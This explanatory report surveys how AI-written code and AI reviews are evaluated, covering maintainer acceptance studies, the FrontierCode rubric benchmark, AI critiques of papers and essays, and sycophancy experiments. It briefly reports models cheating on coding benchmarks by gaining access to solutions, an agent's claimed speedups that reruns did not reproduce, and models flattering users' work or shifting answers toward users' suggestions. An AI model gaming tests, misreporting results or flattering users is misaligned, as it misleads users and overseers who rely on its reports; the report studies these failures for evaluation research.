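Tests can pass wrong code if they don't cover the input that breaks it, and they can fail good code if they require something the task never mentioned, such as the exact wording of an error message. *Autonomous Code Review* (Shakhabov, 2026) reports that programmers screening candidate problems for SWE-bench Verified threw out 68.3% of the sample because of vague descriptions, unfair tests or other faults. People and models can also cheat on tests. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* tracks how often a model would have passed but gets zero because it broke the rules, for example by gaining access to the solution.

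Even perfect tests check only what the code does when it runs. A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept and then have to work with the resulting code, also want code that they can read, follows the project's conventions and will not make later changes harder.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) gives an example from a project that wanted all its warnings to go through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output passes. But if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen.

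### How often maintainers accept code that passes

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study in March 2026 that measured how much these omissions matter. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes meant to fix 95 problems, and all but 31 of the changes had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers treated them like ordinary pull requests (proposed changes to a project), and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written the code.

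The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had really merged, meaning that an earlier reviewer had accepted them into the main version of the code. This time the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treats 68% as the acceptance rate that good code can expect from these reviewers, and divides by it:

adjusted acceptance = share of changes accepted / 0.68

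If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. Averaged across five models, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 35 percentage points below the test pass rate before this adjustment and about 24 points below it after. Even allowing for their inconsistency, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

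The 68% means that the maintainers turned down about a third of the human-written changes their projects had already merged. For comparison, one NeurIPS committee rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted. Much of the disagreement over the code seems to concern finishing touches, since on average the maintainers rated these changes as 90% of the way to being ready.

Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers reject 32% of good changes and never accept a bad one. If they also accepted one bad change in ten, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that about 41% of the model's changes were good, rather than 50%. The baseline is also imprecise because it is based on only 47 changes. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, so the adjusted rate could be anywhere from 63% (with a baseline of 54%) to 43% (with a baseline of 80%). Even with a baseline of 54%, a gap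 of about 17 points would remain.

Some of the maintainers' objections were about style and convention. More seriously, the maintainers also found changes that had passed the tests but did not fix the problem or broke other code. The mix of objections varied by model. GPT-5 was noticeably weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality.

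METR cautions that the study covers only 3 of the benchmark's 12 projects and one way of running the models. The models had a single attempt, whereas human contributors can usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better prompting or feedback would fix many of the faults. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human changes. But METR told them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models.

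The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. The gap between passing tests and satisfying a maintainer seemed to widen by about 10 points a year, but that trend mostly disappears when the analysis includes only models that were the best available at their release. The study is therefore good evidence that the gap exists, but only weak evidence of its size for today's models.

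### Turning a maintainer's standards into a score

A panel of maintainers can't review every new model, so Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, asked maintainers to write their standards down. For its FrontierCode benchmark, more than 20 open-source developers set tasks from their own projects and wrote a rubric for each one, spending over 40 hours per task. The rubrics combine several kinds of check:

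| What the maintainer wants | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| The change solves the problem | Hidden tests. On open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts them to details such as the solution's function names |
| Existing features still work, and the code meets the project's formatting rules | The project's own commands, which must finish without an error |
| The author's new tests are meaningful | The new tests must fail on the original, faulty code |
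| The change touches only what it needs to | Limits on files and lines, and sometimes a language model's check |
| The code is readable and well designed | A language model scores the change against a written criterion, and the score must reach a threshold |

Maintainers mark a criterion as a blocker if failing it would stop them from merging the change, and as a non-blocker otherwise. A solution that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Suppose a rubric has two blockers worth 30 points each and two non-blockers worth 20 each. A change that misses only one non-blocker scores 80, but a change that misses only one blocker scores zero instead of 70. In the warnings example, handling long messages properly was a blocker, so Opus 4.8's version would score zero.

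Each rubric writer also tests the rubric by writing a lazy or deliberately wrong solution to see whether it passes, and an unusual but valid one to see whether it fails. They then write four more solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%, which serve as a small anchor sample for the rubric. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over earlier benchmarks, but they describe it once as fewer wrong solutions passing than on SWE-Bench Pro, and once as fewer errors of both kinds than on leading benchmarks in general. If the first description is right, the figure doesn't show how often the rubrics reject good code.

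Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest score in its comparison.

At least 49.1% of Fable 5.2's solutions must have cleared every blocker, because blocked solutions get zero and no solution gets more than 100%. The share is higher if those solutions missed some non-blockers, so the score does not give the percentage that was good enough to merge. The score also depends on how demanding the rubrics are. Between versions 1.1 and 2.0, Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5% and Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%, although neither model had changed.

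A good human programmer's score is also hard to estimate. Lu and colleagues give no result for people who had not seen the rubrics, and judging by METR's 68%, a good programmer could score well below 100%. Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them, so outsiders can't inspect the criteria, although Artificial Analysis itself runs the benchmark on 132 tasks.

### Language models as judges of patches

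FrontierCode relies on AI verdicts for readability and design, which ordinary tests can't assess. The model's task is narrower than that of a chatbot asked "is this code good?", because a maintainer has already written down what matters. *Introducing FrontierCode* doesn't report how often the model's verdicts match those the maintainer would give. Trying to trick a rubric can expose bad AI verdicts, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

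METR's reviews would make a useful sample for testing AI judges, because they include many changes on which the tests and the maintainers disagreed. The results would need careful interpretation, because METR's figures imply that maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. A judge that rejected all of these changes without reading them would agree with the maintainers more than 60% of the time. Agreement would also depend on how strict the judge is, since merging is a pass-or-fail decision.

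In his November 2026 experiment, Shakhabov tested whether an AI review changes the result. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 took turns as author and reviewer on 12 old problems from five projects. The author wrote a patch, the other model reviewed it, and the author decided which criticisms to accept and could revise the code. Hidden tests checked the patch before and after the review. Of 48 planned runs, 40 finished. Four patches passed both times, and the other 36 failed both times.

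This does not show that AI review is useless. For nine of the 12 problems, the models received only a title, to avoid leaking information that people had added after the fix. None of the 30 finished runs on those problems passed, and a reviewer who doesn't know what the code should do can hardly repair it. The other three problems had fuller descriptions, and six of their ten finished runs failed at first. If review fixed a third of such failures on average, it would still fix none of the six about 9% of the time, and more often if runs on the same problem tend to fail together.

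The reviewer also had one turn, a short limit on its answer and no way to run the code. Both models had been given the problems in earlier pilots. An unchanged test result does not mean the review was wrong, because the author model may not have acted on a correct criticism, or the revision may have made the code easier to read without affecting the tests. Judging the quality of the criticisms requires comparing individual comments.

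### Whether merging is a sound standard

METR's maintainers judged code without knowing who wrote it, and their decisions had no consequences. In real projects, maintainers can see the author's name and history, which affect whether they accept the code. In a 2014 study of 659,501 pull requests, Tsay and colleagues found that an author's earlier contact with a project and social ties to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. In 2021, Wyrich and colleagues found that projects merged 37% of pull requests from bots and 73% of those from people.

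Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, looked for the same effect among AI coding agents. They collected 1,262 attempts by six agents to make software run faster, across 582 projects. Maintainers merged 57% of the attempts they had decided on. The merge rate was about a third for agents with a weak record in the project and 70% for those with a strong one. It ranged from 33% to 84% depending on how readily the project had merged other AI-written changes. The researchers found no clear difference between merged and rejected changes in the type of fix, the description, the tests or the reported measurements. The only difference in the code that remained when they compared changes by the same agent in the same project was that merged changes deleted more. Deletions made up 26% of the lines touched in merged changes, compared with 15% in rejected ones.

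This means that a merge is partly a judgement of the author, and a model trained on a record of merges will learn that judgement along with the maintainers' views on code. It isn't proof of favouritism. An agent may have a strong record in a project because it writes good code for that project, in ways the researchers' categories didn't capture, and a maintainer has good reason to trust an author whose earlier changes worked.

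Qi and colleagues then reran 30 of the merged changes to check the claimed speedups. Eighteen produced the claimed speedup, three produced a smaller one, and nine made no significant difference or slowed the software down. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the software behaved on inputs that its tests did not cover.

A change to Cal.com, an online scheduling service, shows how this can happen. Devin claimed to have cut a calculation from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a stricter time limit for the accompanying test and another approved the change, but nobody reported repeating the measurement. The project merged the change 1.1 hours after Devin proposed it.

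Merged changes still seem more likely than rejected ones to perform as claimed. Of the 23 rejected changes that the researchers managed to rerun, six (26%) did, compared with 60% of the merged ones. The comparison is rough, because the researchers picked the two groups differently and tested the rejected changes in a smaller pilot. Rejections are also hard to learn from, since 61% came with no stated reason.

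FrontierCode's own tasks are another sign that merged code is an imperfect reference solution. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, and Cognition's audits often found subtle faults in the merged versions. In one merged version, an AI agent found a security hole, which Cognition reported to the project.

Blind review against written criteria is therefore a better standard for code quality than the merge record. To predict whether a particular project will accept a change, the merge record is the right standard, including its biases.

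### Code written by a model and code submitted by a user

METR and Cognition both studied code that models had written, so only some of the findings help when a user pastes in their own function and asks whether it is any good.

The 24-point gap and the 49.1% do not carry over to assessing users' code, because they measure how well models write code. A model that writes acceptable code about half the time could be much better at recognising it, or worse. The figures are relevant if a chatbot wrote the user's code, which is now common, though METR tested models that few people still use.

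Tests have the same limits whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Passing every test shows only that a user's code works on the inputs the tests cover, so a chatbot that calls it "ready to merge" on that basis is claiming more than the tests support. The 68% figure applies even more directly to users' own work, since it comes from human-written changes. If a maintainer objects to a contributor's change, another maintainer, or the same one on another day, might well have accepted it.

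A contributor's standing matters here too, but a chatbot given only the code cannot account for it. A newcomer and a long-standing contributor could submit the same patch and have different chances of getting it merged. A model that has the project's written guidelines can reasonably assess whether a change follows them, but predicting whether maintainers will merge it requires the project's history with that author.

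Few users will have a rubric that took a maintainer 40 hours to write, but some of FrontierCode's checks take almost no effort. A user can run the project's formatting and build commands, look for edits to unrelated files, and run any new tests on the old code. Tests that pass on the old code would not have caught the bug.

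## Individual criticisms: AI reviews compared with expert reviews

Two reviewers can give a paper the same score for unrelated reasons. Suppose both recommend rejecting a medical paper, one because the trial had too few patients and the other because the statistical test was wrong. Fixing the first problem would require recruiting more patients, while fixing the second would only require rerunning an analysis. If a model also recommends rejection, on the grounds that the introduction is too long, its verdict matches the reviewers' even though following its advice would fix neither problem.

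### Counting matches and judging comments

One way to assess a model's comments is to count how many of the experts' points they cover:

coverage = expert points that the model also raises / all expert points

Suppose a human reviewer makes ten points about a paper and a model makes five, two of which match the reviewer's. The model's coverage is 20%. Its other three points might be a real error that the reviewer missed, a complaint about a comma and a misreading of the paper, but all three count as failures to match the reviewer.

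Alternatively, experts can judge each comment on its merits, whoever wrote it. The model then gets credit for finding the new error and loses credit for the misreading. But this approach doesn't penalize omissions, so a model that made one safe, correct point and missed everything else would score 100%.

In an early large study, *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (2024), Liang and colleagues counted matches between GPT-4's criticisms and those of human reviewers. GPT-4 reviewed 3,096 papers from Nature journals and 1,709 submissions to ICLR. According to Fichtl and colleagues, its overlap with human feedback was 31% for the Nature papers and 39% for the ICLR submissions, close to the overlap between two human reviewers.

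Reviews that raise more concerns are more likely to match some of those raised by human reviewers. When Fichtl and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models, GPT-5's ICLR reviews raised a median of 36 concerns, compared with 11 for human reviews. GPT-5 covered 52% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had found, while a human reviewer covered 27%. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers calculated the average coverage GPT-5 would have if it raised only as many weaknesses as a typical human reviewer of the same paper. GPT-5 did cover a larger share of the essential concerns (46%) than of the minor ones (12%).

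Coverage also depends on the venue. Human reviewers covered 27% of the weaknesses at ICLR and 14% at Nature Communications, so a model with 20% coverage would score below human reviewers at ICLR but above them at Nature Communications.

### Three questions about 2,960 criticisms

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to judge individual criticisms of papers in their own subfields. The scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals, in the physical, biological and health sciences. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and others from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which reviewed the manuscripts as they stood before peer review. The models could open supplementary files, run the researchers' code and search the web, except for sites where they might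 find the published paper or its reviews.

The scientists answered up to three questions about each criticism, in this order:

1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated? Any slight doubt counted as a no.
2. If so, is it significant, marginally significant (a typo, for example) or not significant?
3. If it is at least marginally significant, does it come with enough evidence?

For example, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper did not document its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce the result, and quoted a passage about values the physicists had fixed using simulations. On the first question, the expert agreed that the paper left these details out. On the second, the expert called the criticism irrelevant to this paper because experiments at CERN keep such material within the collaboration and nobody expects them to publish it. If the expert therefore rated the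 criticism as not significant, the third question, about GPT-5.2's evidence, would not come up. An expert from a field where researchers routinely publish such details might have rated the same criticism as significant.

The table gives averages across papers. The scientist judging each paper chose the best and worst human reviewers. The significance column covers only correct criticisms, and the evidence column only those that were also at least marginally significant. The last column shows the share of all criticisms that were correct, had the top significance rating and came with enough evidence.

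| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewer by about 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 20. The other two models did about as well as the best human. However, all three models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human. About 14% of GPT-5.2's points were wrong or unclear, compared with 8% of the best human's.

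GPT-5.2's lead comes almost entirely from significance. Raters gave the top significance rating to 68% of GPT-5.2's correct criticisms, compared with 53% of the best human's. The evidence question made almost no difference, since raters also found enough evidence in 259 of the 260 cases where they rated a GPT-5.2 criticism correct and highly significant.

### How much the design explains

The scientists agreed least about significance. On 908 criticisms that two scientists judged independently, they chose the same significance level 60% of the time. They agreed on correctness 86% of the time, mainly because they seldom called a criticism wrong. Kappa for correctness was 0.28, which implies that when one scientist called a criticism wrong, the other agreed about a third of the time. Experienced engineers had similar trouble labelling code-review comments as useful or noise for *CR-Bench-v2*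 (2026), and described the work as complex and slow. Random disagreement largely averages out over hundreds of criticisms, so the comparison between reviewers can still be sound, but one expert's verdict on a single criticism is weak evidence.

The models' instructions probably raised the share of AI points judged significant. Kim and colleagues limited each AI review to five points, told the models to include only significant issues, and allowed them to report none. The human reviewers had no limit and averaged almost nine points. The limit probably makes a high percentage easier to reach, although the researchers call it a stricter bar for AI. A human reviewer who submitted only their five best points would also have a higher success rate.

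The best human reviewers made more good criticisms in total. Dividing the ratings by the number of reviews gives about 5.0 criticisms per review that passed all three questions for the best human, compared with 2.4 for GPT-5.2 and 2.2 for the worst human. The best human also made about 5.5 criticisms per review that failed at least one question, compared with 1.7 for GPT-5.2. An author would waste less time on flawed criticisms with GPT-5.2's review, but the best human's review would identify about twice as many important problems.

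The scientists picked the best human reviewer after reading all the reviews, which favoured the humans because GPT-5.2 had to beat the best reviewer rather than a typical one. The scientists could also tell which criticisms came from AI, because those followed a fixed format with quotations, and this could have biased them for or against the AI. Even with websites blocked, a model could have recalled a published paper from its training.

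The journals eventually published all 82 papers, so none had a flaw that the editors considered fatal and the authors could not fix. The most valuable thing a reviewer can do with a bad paper is find the flaw that should prevent its publication, and this study can't show whether models do that as well as people.

To test newer models without recruiting the scientists again, Kim and colleagues built PeerReview Bench, which has an AI judge assess reviews of 78 papers. It combines both approaches. Precision is the share of a model's criticisms that pass all three questions, and recall is the share of successful human criticisms that the model also makes. The overall score is:

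F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5.4 had a precision of 93.8% and a recall of 26.6%, for an F1 of 41.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 had lower precision (71.5%) but higher recall (39.0%), for an F1 of 50.5%. When the researchers raised GPT-5.4's limit from five points to 15, its average review grew from 3.6 points to 7.4, and its precision rose slightly to 95.5%. This suggests that the five-point limit may not have inflated the models' precision much.

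However, the AI judge is more lenient than the scientists, by an amount that varies between models. It passed 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, while the scientists passed 60.0%. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the figures were 53.4% and 50.2%. The models wrote new reviews for the benchmark, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap for only GPT-5.2. The benchmark could therefore mislead users about which model is better and how many of a model's criticisms an expert would accept.

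### New criticisms and shared ones

Kim and colleagues also checked which criticisms matched, counting two as the same if they were about the same problem with the same part of the paper. If one reviewer says that Figure 2 lacks error bars and another dislikes its colours, the criticisms count as different.

Of the AI criticisms, 26% were ones that no human reviewer had raised. The scientists judged 82% of these correct, and 48% passed all three questions, only a little below the 55% for AI criticisms that humans had also raised. About one AI criticism in eight was therefore both new and fully successful. Counting matches with human reviews would treat all the new criticisms as failures.

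A single AI reviewer made about 27% of the points that a given human reviewer made, and a second human made about 26% of them. Together, the three models criticised 83% of the parts of the papers that the human reviewers criticised, but made only 46% of the same criticisms. Authors who replaced their human reviewers with the three models would therefore miss about half of the human reviewers' criticisms.

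The models' criticisms were much more alike than the humans'. When the researchers paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another, about 21% of pairs from two different models matched, compared with about 3% of pairs from two humans. Part of this gap comes from review length. If two reviews share half their points, 12.5% of pairs match when each review has four points (2 of 16), but only 6.25% match when each has eight (4 of 64). Human reviews were about twice as long as AI reviews, so length could explain roughly a twofold difference, but the actual difference is about sixfold.

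The human figure is also uncertain. GPT-5.4 did the matching, because there were 65,704 pairs. On 164 pairs that the researchers had labelled themselves, it found 87.1% of the real matches and wrongly matched 3.2% of the rest. The researchers corrected for these errors:

true share = (observed share − 0.032) / (0.871 − 0.032)

For human reviewers, an observed 6.0% becomes about 3%, with a confidence interval from 0 to 7.7%. The interval for pairs of models is 16% to 25%, so the models clearly overlap more than the human reviewers do, though the size of the ratio is very uncertain. The models all had the same instructions. Different instructions, such as asking one model to check only the statistics, might make their reviews less alike, but the study did not test this.

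### What AI reviewers get wrong

Kim and colleagues sorted the scientists' 260 comments about weaknesses in the AI reviews into 16 types. The most common type, with 54 comments, was unfamiliarity with a field's norms, as in the CERN example. Another 46 comments were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. In both types, the AI review had often made a true observation but exaggerated its importance.

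In 37 comments, scientists pointed out that a model had criticised a paper for omitting something it contained. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of air pollution in China for not correcting a known error in climate models, which tend to underestimate fine particles there. The paper described its correction over several lines and gave the equation. The researchers attribute these mistakes to limited memory, because a model that has read too much text at once replaces earlier parts with a summary and can lose details.

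The other common complaints were that the three models repeated each other (28 comments) and that their reviews were vague or wordy without asking for a clear change (24). The scientists chose which faults to mention, so these counts don't measure how often each fault occurred.

The scientists also praised the models, most often for checking statistics (45 comments) and reading the submitted code (28). GPT-5.2 found that the main formula in a paper on simulating electrons did not match the written algorithm, and used the code to show why the difference mattered. No other reviewer had checked this. The expert was impressed and admitted to not regularly reading code because it takes too long.

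### Comments on code

Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) compared ChatGPT with human code reviewers in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*. They read 739 human comments on 240 pull requests and kept the 447 that recommended an improvement. ChatGPT, running the now outdated GPT-4 Turbo, made the same recommendation in 10% of cases. The figure rises to 23% if partial matches are included, such as finding the same problem but suggesting a different fix.

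ChatGPT also made 1,189 comments that matched no human comment. The researchers examined 292 of these and felt able to judge 269. They considered 43% meaningful, 25% not meaningful, and 32% generic, such as advice to double-check the change. One meaningful comment pointed out a bug that the human reviewer had missed, in which the code shortened one list of website names and then saved it over a different list. If the sample is typical, ChatGPT made more than 450 meaningful comments that counting only matches would leave out. However, the researchers did not work on these projects, so the developers might have disagreed with their judgments.

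Giving ChatGPT more context made its reviews worse. With all the changed files and many related ones, it matched only 4% of human comments. It also found nothing wrong with 56% of the pull requests, up from 4% with less context. A newer model might handle the extra text better, but pasting in more material doesn't always improve a review.

Newer coding agents did even worse in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), a study of reviews of instruction files, the plain-language rules that tell coding agents how to work on a project. The researchers collected 1,962 concerns and checked each one by looking at whether the author later changed the text, how people replied, and whether the claim was true. Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code then reviewed the same changes and raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the concerns. A judge had to quote a passage from the AI review that raised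 the same concern before counting a match.

The claim in the paper's title is stronger than this design can support. Yang and colleagues don't report what share of the concerns a second human reviewer would have raised, and in the Nature study that share was only about a quarter. The agents also reviewed whole pull requests, most of which probably changed other files too, so they may have commented mainly on the code. Even so, 3.9% is low enough that a project should not rely on a general AI review to check its instruction files.

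Some of what models miss depends on a project's history. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents spot choices between designs that both work. For example, one way of clearing memory is faster overall, and another keeps the computer more responsive. The best existing agent had an F1 of 0.213 against the choices that human reviewers had discussed. Supplying relevant decisions from past discussions and using a more structured review process raised F1 to 0.259. The CERN criticism probably had the same cause, since the model did not know which practices insiders had already settled on.

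Researchers can also measure how developers respond to review comments. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 review conversations and found that projects adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, counted about 71% of 53,086 AI comments as useful, mostly because a person had marked the discussion as resolved, which takes one click and requires no change to the code. Adoption is the stricter test, but it also depends on more than quality, because a contributor may need the human reviewer's approval and can safely ignore the AI.

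### Feedback on essays

*Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) compared models' feedback on essays with expert teachers' feedback in three university writing courses. Most models commented on most of the aspects that teachers did, but in different proportions. They also adapted little to the stage of the draft or the student's level. A correct comment on punctuation, for example, can come too early in the drafting process. Experts judging comments one at a time, as in the Nature study, would miss this problem unless they considered timing as part of significance.

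Earlier comparisons gave mixed results. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) cites a study by Steiss and colleagues in which AI feedback did not outperform human feedback on accuracy, clear instructions for improvement, choice of priorities or supportive tone. In a German experiment described in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), trainee teachers who didn't know whether their feedback came from a teacher or a model found both about equally helpful and motivating. These findings are compatible because students who don't yet know how to fix their work may not notice when advice is wrong or focuses on the wrong problem.

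Another approach is to test whether the feedback leads to a better essay. *FeedEval* (2026) describes a system that separates good AI feedback from bad. Three education experts rated samples of both on a five-point scale. The good feedback averaged 4.67 for usefulness but 3.02 for fitting the rubric, so advice can be useful without addressing what earns marks. A small language model revised 300 essays using each kind of feedback, and the experts preferred the version based on the good feedback 70% of the time. This shows that the advice was usable, but students may ignore or misunderstand comments that a model carries out.

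### Criticisms a reader can check

Users can anchor a critique by asking for criticisms in a form that they can check. Kim and colleagues told their models to make one claim per criticism, name the journal's criterion and quote the passages that supported it. A student could ask for the same, and also for how much each point matters. For an essay on school uniforms, one criticism might look like this:

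| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Quotation | "Everyone knows that uniforms reduce bullying." |
| Criterion | Evidence: the rubric asks for support for each main claim |
| Problem | The essay gives no source or example for this claim |
| Importance | High, because the whole second section depends on it |
| How to check | Look for a source or example anywhere in the essay |

The quotation lets the student confirm that the essay contains the sentence, but it cannot prove that something is missing. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a real sentence from the air pollution paper and was still wrong, because the correction was elsewhere in the paper. If an AI review lists something as missing, the student should search the whole essay before adding it.

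Naming the criterion behind a criticism helps separate the rubric's requirements from the model's preferences. If a model criticizes a one-sentence paragraph but can't connect the criticism to any criterion, the student can treat it as a matter of taste.

A problem's importance is the hardest part to check, since even specialists often disagreed about it. The model needs a standard to compare the problem with, such as the rubric's descriptions of levels 3 and 4, a journal's reporting rules or a project's past decisions. It can then explain that fixing the problem would satisfy a particular requirement for level 4, which the student can read.

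Asking for a specific fix also helps. In the study by Cynthia and colleagues, suggested code was the strongest predictor that developers would resolve a comment, and developers were less likely to act on long, complex comments. A proposed fix is easier to test than a general complaint, because the student can make the change and see whether the paragraph improves. The request should also allow the model to report no serious problems, as the instructions in the Nature study did, because a student who demands five faults will probably get five even if the essay has only two.

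## Experiments that change the presentation but not the work

Suppose a student asks a chatbot to score the same essay in two separate chats, saying in one that she wrote it and in the other that a classmate did. If the scores are 5 and 3, at least one is wrong, because the essay did not change. Researchers use this design when they have no correct score to compare with. They keep the work the same, vary something that should not affect its quality, and measure how much the assessment changes.

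These experiments can prove that a model has a fault, but a model that passes may still be inaccurate. A model that gives every essay a 4 would pass because its scores never change. It would fail the reverse test, in which researchers ruin the work and check whether the score falls. Earlier essay-scoring engines sometimes failed that test too. In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built a program that generated grammatical but meaningless essays from a few keywords, and commercial engines gave them high scores.

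A single pair of scores is also weak evidence, because a model's scores vary from one run to the next. Macharla Vasu and colleagues had six models review each of ten conference papers ten times. On a ten-point scale, ratings of the same paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 for four of the models and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two single ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the student could easily see a half-point gap by chance. Averaging ten ratings of each version reduces that 0.7 to about 0.2. Studies of hundreds of papers can detect much smaller average shifts.

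### What the user says about the work

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues asked chatbots to comment on poems, arguments and solutions to maths problems. In some requests, the user claimed to like or dislike the piece, or said whether they had written it. The comments were more positive when the user claimed to like the piece or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed the opposite. The researchers called this pattern feedback sycophancy.

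Few later studies have tested praise of users' work so directly. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers, of which 44 covered models that give in to a user's factual error, only 12 covered open praise of the user's abilities, character or work, and one covered less obvious behaviour such as lowering standards. Most of the evidence on newer models therefore comes from related tasks.

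*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) measured how often four models praised users more than they deserved. On moral reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41.9% of its responses, GPT-5.4 in 53.9%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 67.7%. Claude's rate was only 1.3% on economics questions and 0.3% on chemistry questions. Most of the praise was for the user's answer rather than for the user's intelligence or effort. Like moral questions, essays and grant proposals have no answer key, so these models probably overpraise them too. But the lack of a key also makes it harder to establish that the praise was excessive.

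Multiple-choice questions avoid that problem. In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) gave five OpenAI models 14,042 of them, sometimes adding a student's suggestion such as "Is it C?" With the smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by as much as 15 percentage points and a right one raised it by about the same amount. The model was therefore least likely to give the right answer to students who had the wrong one. Suggestions affected larger models less, but newer models weren't always better. GPT-4.1 switched to an answer the student had mentioned on 6.2% of questions, compared with 4.4% for the older GPT-4o.

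Students are right more often than chance, so a student's guess is some evidence about the answer, and a small shift toward that guess could be reasonable. The shifts in GPT-4.1 nano were sometimes far too large to justify this way. On one question, it gave the right answer a probability of 63.7% when the student suggested nothing, and 1% when the student asked about a wrong answer.

More recent models resist some kinds of pressure and not others. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job to take. Older models tended to agree more when asked "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when asked "Is Luna the better choice?" Many of the newest models agreed less, by 42 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 28 points for GPT-6.1 Sol.

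That apparent cure for sycophancy depends on the wording. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by an average of 24 points over the plain question, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. Ending the sentence with "maybe?" instead of "right?" also produced more agreement in 103 of them. Parikh concludes that the newer models react to the form of the request rather than to the user's evident wish for agreement. If a company tests its models with a fixed set of leading questions, sycophancy could disappear from the results while users who phrase things differently still encounter it.

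*Ask don't tell*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute by Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, found much more sycophancy in responses to statements than to questions. Sycophancy increased with the certainty the user expressed, and was worse when the user wrote in the first person. Parikh's result for "I've settled on Luna" fits this pattern, but the newer models' reaction to "right?" is an exception. A writer who says "I'm convinced this is my best chapter" will probably get a more flattering assessment than one who asks how good the chapter is.

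### Tone and verdict

Researchers can also keep the facts of a dispute and change who tells the story. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,591 posts from a web forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had sided with the poster in every case. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's side, and 11 models gave a short verdict on both versions. On average, the models told both sides they were not in the wrong in 48% of the conflicts. A model could likewise tell both an author and a rival that they were right about the same paper, although the study did not test this.

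Cheng and colleagues also report that models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than people did. That figure is harder to interpret because it covers emotional validation, indirect advice and unchallenged assumptions rather than verdicts. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) shows that warmer wording can raise sycophancy scores without changing the verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra rewrote people's replies to such posts to engage more warmly with the poster, and the rewritten replies scored as considerably more sycophantic even though the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases. The 48% figure avoids this problem because it counts only verdicts.

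In a survey of 106 experts by Ye and colleagues, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems. The experts mostly accepted that flattery and unwarranted praise count as sycophancy, but were divided over softened criticism. A student who wants to know her level needs to know whether softening the criticism also changed the score.

### What the developers say they want

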